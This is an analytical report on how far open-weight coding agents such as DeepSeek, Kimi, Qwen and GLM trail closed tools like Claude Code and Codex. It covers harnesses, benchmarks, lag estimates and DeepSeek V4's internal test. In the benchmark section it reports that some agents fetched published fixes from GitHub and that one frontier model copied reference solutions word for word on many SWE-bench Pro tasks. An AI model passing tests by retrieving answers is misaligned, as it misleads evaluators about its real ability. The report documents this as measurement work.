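# Open-weight coding agents as a fallback for AI labs denied closed frontier tools

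## What counts as a fallback and what a lab would lose

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. AI labs now use such agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write much of their code and run many of their experiments. These are closed frontier tools, meaning that they are the strongest on sale and that both companies keep the underlying models on their own servers, so customers can use them only through the companies' services. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download. The main families are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM.

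If a lab's engineers lose access to Claude Code or Codex, the lab still has its staff, chips and unfinished experiments. The engineers can download an open-weight model, connect it to their tools and keep working. That replacement is the lab's fallback, and the question is how much slower the research would be with it.

### Open weights and closed services

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot also planned to release the weights within days, which would let other organisations host and modify K3 themselves. A lab running its own copy would not depend on Moonshot's capacity or willingness to serve it, but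 would need enough hardware to run an enormous model.

Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The missing recipe hardly matters to a lab that only needs a working coding agent as a fallback, but it would matter a good deal if the lab had to build the next model itself.

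### Model and harness

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model: its standing instructions, its tools, the way tool output comes back to it, and the trimming of conversations that have grown too long.

A typical run starts with a bug report. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) uses one about a Python function, `DatetimeIndex.to_period()`, that fails on timestamps with a time zone. The harness sends the model the report and a list of tools. The model has not seen the code, which may run to thousands of files, so it replies with a command, perhaps a search for the function's name. The harness runs the command and returns the output. The model opens the most likely file, writes a short script that reproduces the failure, and reads the error message.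 Then it edits a few lines and runs the script again. If the error is gone, it runs the project's tests, and if one of those now fails, it reads the new message and edits the code again. The run ends when the model returns an answer instead of another command, or when it hits a limit on steps or time.

A lab that loses Claude can still run this loop, because harnesses are ordinary software and some are open source. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models inside Claude Code through a compatibility layer. They also measured how much the choice of harness affects results. On 45 of the hardest tasks in a standard benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and 38 with the open-source OpenCode. Across seven models, switching harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks,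 the same share as running the identical set-up a second time. Switching the model changed the result on 26%.

Changing the harness also usually makes little difference to an open-weight model's score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three such models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model.

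Some earlier results point to larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited the model to a very short context (the text it can see at once). Just trimming old tool output and interrupting stalled work raised its complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. A lab that cut a large open-weight model's context to fit it onto too few chips could face similar conditions. With adequate hardware, losing the harness seems to lower pass rates only slightly. The choice of harness can still make a large difference to cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task under Claude Code and 1.36 under OpenCode.

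### Degrees of denial

In the mildest case, a lab loses only the newest model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, about level with the previous Claude, Fable 5.1. On this index, a lab would lose roughly as much by going back one Claude release as by switching to the best open-weight model.

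Losing one vendor, as companies cut off from Claude have done, is a mild loss as long as another vendor will still sell to the lab. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Engineers would have to adapt their habits and scripts, but the new agent would not be noticeably weaker.

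A lab would have to rely on open-weight models only if it lost all closed tools, which is the severe case. Such a loss would probably require a government order or several vendors adopting the same policy.

Some labs can also fall back on a private model better than anything they have released. If Anthropic cut off OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's engineers would use their own models rather than an open-weight one such as Kimi. A Chinese lab that publishes weights may also have a stronger model in-house, and if so, the figures for released models overstate its loss. Losing access should most hurt organizations with no frontier model of their own, such as university groups and smaller companies.

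### The gap that denial opens and the gap that was there already

Leading labs use models internally before they sell them, and they may never sell some of them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. A competitor with a full Claude subscription does not get those models, so it has this disadvantage whether or not it ever loses access to Claude.

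Losing access to closed tools sets a lab back by the gap between the best model on sale and the best open-weight model. Suppose Anthropic's internal model is four months ahead of its product (an invented figure), and the best open-weight model is three months behind that product, which is about what Raschka finds. A cutoff would then increase the lag between the lab's tools and those of Anthropic's own researchers by three months, from four to seven.

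The two gaps are easy to confuse because the most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from inside Anthropic. A lab that loses Claude Code does not lose Anthropic's internal speed-up, because it never had that speed-up.

### What the public coding benchmarks test

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real GitHub issues, which human annotators screened for clarity and fairness. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch. The grader then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some failed before the original fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The score is the share of tasks where all these tests pass. Most tasks are small. In a breakdown by Huawei's team in *openJiuwen* (2026), 455 of the 500 have an estimated repair time of under an hour. The fixes are also public, and when Liu and Han let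 agents use the web in early runs, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the real fix from GitHub. The strongest models also have no room left to improve their scores.

SWE-bench Pro uses the same format with harder tasks. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The fixes often span several files, and each task comes with a written specification. The benchmark also had serious faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the tasks, mostly because the tests checked for something the instructions never mentioned or the grading software was faulty. They also report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those without access to GitHub.

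On the 642 tasks in the corrected version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Kimi K3 scores 97.5%, a difference of two points. Opus 5 fails four tasks and K3 fails sixteen. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Opus 5 fails one and K3 fails six. How much this gap matters to a lab depends on how much of its work resembles the hard tasks, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line inside an isolated machine and an instruction, such as building a Linux kernel from source with a custom message or setting up a git server that publishes to a website. Task-specific checks then test the result, for example whether a file exists or a service responds. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 28 of them have been repaired since the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex has the top score, 87.4%. These tasks are closer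 than bug-fixing to the routine work around an experiment, but only seven of the 89 fall under machine learning or model training.

### Lag, time horizon and research acceleration

Lag is the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current level. Raschka counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. Lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a figure without its date is hard to use.

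A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages their successful times to get the task's length. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and never solved another third.

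If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles at a steady rate, open models' lag in months can be converted into a ratio of task lengths, which is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Mozilla, working from METR's data, puts the lag at about 4.4 months and closed models' doubling time at 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would raise the ratio to 2.1 for the same lag. A constant lag in months therefore leaves open models further behind in task length when closed models improve faster.

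Research acceleration is how many times faster a lab's research goes with AI tools than it would without them. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes a factor of about 1.7 to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the assessment on trust.

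Speeding up researchers also does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithmic gains would have to come two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those gains takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, and computing power does not grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy ideas are found first. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but labour speed-ups do seem to produce smaller gains in progress, which would reduce the harm of losing access to closed tools. Under the same assumption, a fallback that halved the speed-up in labour would slow the search for better algorithms by a factor of about 1.4.

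Benchmark scores are an even less direct measure of what a lab would lose. They don't measure speed, so a pass in the fifth minute counts the same as one in the forty-ninth. Every task also comes with a clear specification and an automatic check, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try and waiting for results. In a discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, the limiting case was that even instant coding could at most double output if other work takes half the time and nothing can substitute for it.

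Closed models are weak at some of that other work too. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. A lab without closed models loses nothing on tasks where even the best of them doesn't help.

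## How far open-weight models trailed closed ones, 2024 to 2026

Estimates of the lag in the first half of 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Most cover the same few models but use different tests and count the months differently. The range matters to a lab planning a fallback because, with task lengths doubling every four months, open-weight models four months behind can handle tasks half as long as closed models can, while those nine months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long.

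### The models of 2024

No lab would fall back on the models of 2024 now, but their scores show a pattern that recurred later. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, came out in June 2024, a month after OpenAI's GPT-4o. It nearly matched GPT-4o at writing short functions but resolved fewer than half as many issues in real codebases. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported 90.2% for the open-weight model and 91.0% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, where a model writes 164 short Python functions from their descriptions. On the original SWE-bench, the larger pool of GitHub issues behind SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 12.7% and 26.7%.

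Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5-Coder model followed in late 2024. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives it 92.7% on HumanEval, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both at 92.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, it scored 31.4%, about the same as Claude's 31.6%. But it was well behind OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 60.0%.

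DeepSeek V3, released on December 26, 2024, was the first open-weight model to do fairly well at repairing real code. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it solves 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 50.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.8% for GPT-4o and 24.5% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists V3 at 32.4% in the OpenHands harness, almost ten points below DeepSeek's own figure. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) tested V3 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within one system and found that V3 scored six points lower, on a sample of only 100 tasks.

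### Releases from 2025 to spring 2026

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and it matched OpenAI's four-month-old o1-preview on several tests. It was much less impressive as a coding agent. *Skywork-SWE* lists R1 as solving 34.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, less than two points more than V3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but a lab that lost access to Claude in early 2025 would have had a poor replacement, even though open-weight models looked very close to the frontier at the time.

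In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder. Chen (2025) reported on launch day, in *China's Alibaba Releases Open-Source AI Coding Model That Rivals Claude 4*, that Alibaba called Qwen3-Coder's performance on SWE-bench comparable to the Claude 4 series from Anthropic. The top SWE-bench Verified entries of 2025 listed in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) still ran on closed models. The best entry scored 76.4% with Claude 4 Sonnet as its only model.

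By February 2026 the gap on this benchmark had almost closed, according to the developers' own figures. *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* lists those scores as 80.9% for the closed Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 80.2% for MiniMax M2.5, 77.8% for GLM-5 and 76.8% for Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models.

The gap is larger on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares open-weight releases with the highest-scoring closed model on sale at the time, using Epoch's scores as of May 2026.

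| Open-weight release | ECI | Leading closed model then | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 (history) | 133.1 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.8 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 142.2 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | 7.0 |
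| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 146.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 6.1 |

The gap fluctuated. Qwen3-235B Thinking came within two points of the leader on July 25, 2025, but GPT-5 more than doubled that distance two weeks later. GLM-5 was much closer to the frontier on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than on ECI, which covers a wider set of tests. It was three points behind Opus 4.5, a model less than three months old, on SWE-bench Verified, but its ECI score was slightly below that of o3, from April 2025.

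### How Epoch turns many benchmarks into one score

Epoch AI's index uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Averaging benchmark scores would not work, because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks and old benchmarks no longer separate new models. Epoch described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

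Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly from published results, and can place the benchmarks on a common scale because some models were tested on several of them. It sets the units of that scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

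In Epoch's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. By the formula, going from 150 to 158 points raises a model's expected score from 59% to 73% on WeirdML and from 72% to 93% on ARC-AGI. An eight-point gap is easy to notice, but the weaker model can still do most of what the stronger one can.

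*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index's points to IQ points, whose spacing comes from modelling assumptions, so an eight-point gap need not mean the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Scores also shift when Epoch refits the index. Kimi K2's score rose from 134.8 in October 2025 to 140.6 in May 2026, although the model had not changed. It is therefore safer to compare gaps within one edition than scores across editions.

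### From points to months

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch found the best open-weight model available on each day. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was no better than that open-weight model. The lag for each day is the time since that date.

Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025. Taken at face value, these scores put K2.6 at least five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two may be level.

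Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled data and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous because an open-weight model can get credit for matching a closed model that is probably better. Under this rule, Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch gave no interval for the four-month lag.

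Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, covered January 2023 to October 2025. It put the average lag at 3.5 months (given as three in the headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied considerably over the period. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared in September 2024.

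The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well within the October estimate's uncertainty interval, and Epoch had changed how it calculated the average.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no newer estimate of the overall lag. The later estimates cover narrower abilities and give longer lags: about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

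### The Artificial Analysis series

*How far behind is open-source AI?* includes a series by yaroslavvb (2026) based on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten evaluations from the testing company Artificial Analysis (*GLM-5 Scales Up*). The series covers the 23 of 324 open-weight models that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. For each one, it gives the number of months since a closed model first scored at least as high.

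DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag, at 9.8 months, because its score matched that of Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest, trailing Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.2 months. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when the series ended on June 17, 2026, trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months.

Open-weight models may not have caught up as quickly as the series suggests, because its starting point is doubtful. DeepSeek V3's lag is 3.5, 7 or 9.8 months depending on the index. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, V3 had 132.3 points, a level closed models first passed 3.5 months before it, with o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. Cloutier and colleagues, using four tests typical of the period, found V3 about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The 9.8-month figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which applies today's hard tests to old models, and yaroslavvb warns that the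 oldest all score so low that their ordering is noisy. A similar effect may have raised the figure for V3.

Cloutier and colleagues also conclude that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide recent history into eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. It took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, with R1's May 2025 update, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, with Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the time halves with each era. However, there are only three eras, and the last result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it.

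There is little evidence that the gap has narrowed over the long run. Epoch's estimates stay roughly flat, and the comparison of public and private tests below shows the gap widening since R1.

### Matching an older model and reaching the current one

A lag of 3.4 months is the age of a closed model about as good as GLM-5.2, not the time open-weight models will need to reach the current frontier. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the level GPT-5.4 had reached in March. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. How long open-weight models will take to reach 60 can't be measured until one does.

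The gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten points behind o1 on Epoch's index, because o1 was a large jump, but closed models had passed V3's level only 3.5 months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was six points behind the leading closed model but at least five months late. Epoch compares the average eight-point gap of early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is about twice the four-month lag, partly because the rule for catching up is generous and partly because closed models improve in uneven steps.

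A lab that loses access would first notice the gap to the current model. An engineer who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would immediately be working with a model that scores nine points lower on the index. The time lag still helps in judging what that gap means in practice, because many engineers remember what they could do with GPT-5.4 in March.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 newsletter article, argues that American companies spend months testing models before release, while Chinese labs use that time to improve their scores. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Comparing release dates therefore makes Chinese developers look closer to American ones than they are. But release dates are the right measure for a customer's fallback, because a cutoff takes away only models on sale.

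### Public and private tests

In a spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Organisers of private benchmarks keep all or most of the questions hidden from developers.

The method sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and R1 crossed them on January 20, 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months dated to January 2025. The result is based on about 110 such crossings. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

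This growth contradicts the Artificial Analysis series less than it seems to. They disagree mainly about early 2025. R1 was strong on mathematics and science questions, which make up much of the older public data, while the current Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to agents' work. For spring 2026, the gap of four to six months on public tests matches Epoch's figure.

Epoch, too, warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of the gap may be too low. The reason they do worse matters to a lab because its codebase is a private benchmark.

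### Contamination and tuning

One explanation is contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Alibaba's team tried to prevent this for Qwen2.5-Coder by deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive words with HumanEval and several other benchmarks. This filter catches copies but would miss translated or reworded solutions.

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination, since any developer that trains on GitHub code, whether its models are closed or open-weight, may have included the published fixes. Contamination would explain why open-weight models look closer to closed ones on public tests only if it raised their scores more, and none of the comparisons measures this.

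A more likely cause is that developers tune their models to known tests. They can do this without the actual questions by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and training on those, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy. Epoch also suggests that open-weight developers do more of it. A smaller company that needs attention for a new release has a reason to, while Anthropic and OpenAI learn what to fix from the complaints of their many paying customers. GLM-5 scored close to Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but far below the leaders on Epoch's index. Heavy tuning would produce that pattern, but so would a model being better at coding than at other things.

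SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work in August 2026, although the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they selected. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### Small samples and different tasks

Several features of the private tests could exaggerate the lag. Organisers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed models may have had some exposure to ARC-AGI's questions. Organisers also tend to test more closed models, which gives them more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

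The 110 crossings provide less evidence than 110 independent ones would, because they cover about three years and two kinds of test, and a strong release such as R1 produces many at once. Claude Opus 4.7 initially decided which crossings to accept, and the human researchers overruled some of its decisions.

The two groups of tests also cover different subjects. The public group includes school and university questions, mathematics, and two coding tests, Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench. The private group covers visual puzzles, trick questions, very hard mathematics and the recall of long stories, and only two of its tests, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, are closely related to a coding agent's work. Some of the extra months of lag may therefore reflect abilities that open-weight developers neglect and that a lab's engineers would not need.

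METR's result suggests that the longer lag applies to coding as well, though it covers only one open-weight model. METR estimated a time horizon of just under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That is about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, in February.

Even apart from contamination, a near-tie on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are mostly short, is weak evidence that two models would be equally useful on an unfamiliar codebase. With 500 tasks and a score near 80%, chance alone gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way. In February 2026, MiniMax M2.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.7 points, or three or four tasks, and GLM-5 trailed Opus by about fifteen tasks. Developers also choose their own harnesses, and DeepSeek V3's score varied by ten points across harnesses.

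GLM-5.2 gives the clearest comparison because several groups tested it. It trailed closed models by 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks and like Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed.

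Long hacking attacks resemble a coding agent's harder jobs in that the model has to follow a plan through many steps without losing track, though hacking is not the same as research engineering. In mid-2026, open-weight models probably trail closed ones by about three to five months on short, well-specified coding tasks and six to eight months on long tasks involving code they have never seen.

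## DeepSeek V4 tested on its developers' own work

The lags measured so far come from tasks that outsiders chose, and few of those tasks resemble work inside an AI lab. DeepSeek's April 2026 technical report on V4 includes a test much closer to that work, which compared V4 with several Claude models on coding tasks from the company's own research and development.

V4 comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can take in a million tokens at once, which matters for agents because the output of every command they run accumulates in the context. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at that length V4-Pro needs about a quarter of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing the context. V4-Pro is still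 a very large model to run, with a download of about 862 gigabytes according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter review from release day.

DeepSeek (2026) says in its release announcement that it already uses V4 for its in-house agentic coding, and that the model works inside Claude Code and OpenCode. So its engineers were already working roughly as a lab cut off from Claude would have to.

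### How DeepSeek built the test

More than 50 DeepSeek engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks. These included adding features, fixing bugs, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and finding the causes of faults. The tasks involved PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks; CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips; and the languages Rust and C++. Each came with its original codebase, an environment for running the code, and a scoring rubric prepared by people. DeepSeek then filtered the tasks for quality and kept 30.

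DeepSeek's test is much closer to a lab's daily work than the public benchmarks are. Few of Terminal-Bench's tasks involve machine learning, whereas AI researchers use PyTorch and CUDA all the time. DeepSeek's tasks are also internal, so their solutions are unlikely to be in the Claude models' training data, while fixes on GitHub may be.

DeepSeek reports only pass rates. Each rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 30, which suggests that every model attempted each task once. The table also shows these task counts and a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

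| Model | Solved out of 30 | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 13% | 5–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 47% | 30–64% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-Max | 20 | 67% | 49–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 22 | 73% | 56–86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking (probably) | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |

"Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts. V4-Pro-Max is V4-Pro set to its highest level of reasoning effort. The top-scoring model appears to be Opus 4.6 Thinking. That would fit DeepSeek's statement, quoted by Handy AI, that its engineers found V4-Pro better than Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.6 without thinking, but still behind Opus 4.6 with thinking.

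DeepSeek concludes that V4 approaches the level of Opus 4.5. But the closest match, 67% against 70%, compares V4 at full effort with Opus 4.5 without thinking, a difference of one task. When both models reason at length, the difference is two tasks. Hugging Face goes further, citing this test among others to claim that V4-Pro is at parity with frontier closed models on agent tasks. It reports the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 but omits the 80% score, which most undermines its claim.

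At face value, V4 failed ten tasks and the top Claude model failed six. Engineers who switched from that Claude model to V4 would have two-thirds more failures to find and fix.

### What thirty tasks can show

Thirty tasks are too few to measure the models' pass rates precisely. If a model's true pass rate is p and it attempts n tasks, the standard error of its measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For V4, that is √(0.67 × 0.33/30), or 8.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the top Claude model and 9.1 for Sonnet 4.5.

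The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. V4 is 13 points behind the top Claude model, with a standard error of about 11, so the 95% interval runs from 9 points better to 35 points worse. The test cannot rule out that a lab would lose nothing by switching, or that it would lose a third of the tasks its agents now complete.

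The models all attempted the same tasks, and comparing results task by task can be more precise than comparing totals. DeepSeek did not publish the individual results, but given the totals, the evidence of a difference would be strongest if the top Claude model solved every task that V4 solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would have been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Even this would be weak evidence of a difference, and it would be weaker still if V4 solved any task that Claude failed.

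DeepSeek writes that V4 "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5, which solved six fewer tasks. V4 is probably better, but the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if V4 solved every task that Sonnet solved. If V4 failed one of those tasks, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Running the test again could also change the ranking. Liu and Han found that 13% of results changed when they repeated identical runs. At that rate, about four of the 30 results would change, so the one-task gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 doesn't show which model is better.

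Larger differences are easier to trust. V4 is clearly better than Haiku 4.5, and the top Claude model is clearly better than Sonnet 4.5. The Claude models also ranked as expected from their sizes and ages, which is some evidence that the tasks measure coding ability. V4 was most likely about as good as Opus 4.5 on this work and somewhat worse than Opus 4.6.

DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks, which might have been enough to show whether the gap between success rates of 67% and 80% was real. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size requires about 170 tasks if the models' results are independent, and usually fewer if the models all attempt the same tasks. Many of the 200 may have been unusable, but keeping more of them would have been more informative about this gap, even if the set was slightly messier.

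### Advantages V4 may have had

DeepSeek chose and filtered the tasks, published the scores, and had a product to promote. Most of the likely biases favour V4, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

The filter is the biggest unknown, because it removed 85% of the tasks and DeepSeek does not give the criteria. A quality filter would normally discard tasks with unclear instructions. DeepSeek's staff say that V4 misinterprets vague prompts, so such a filter would remove some of the tasks V4 handles worst. Researchers often give vague instructions because they have not yet worked out exactly what they want.

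V4 may also have had an advantage from training on DeepSeek's own code. DeepSeek trained it to act as an agent by having it practise with real tools on the company's own platform, but does not say whether the training data included internal code. If it did, V4 would have been trained on libraries and coding habits that were new to Claude. Another lab that downloaded V4 would not get this advantage on its own codebase unless it trained the model further, which open weights allow.

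The scoring also left room for judgment, because somebody has to apply a rubric. Rubrics suit tasks such as diagnosing a fault, where no automatic test can check the answer. For a separate test on 30 Chinese office tasks, DeepSeek says its graders did not know which model had produced which document, but it does not say this about the coding test.

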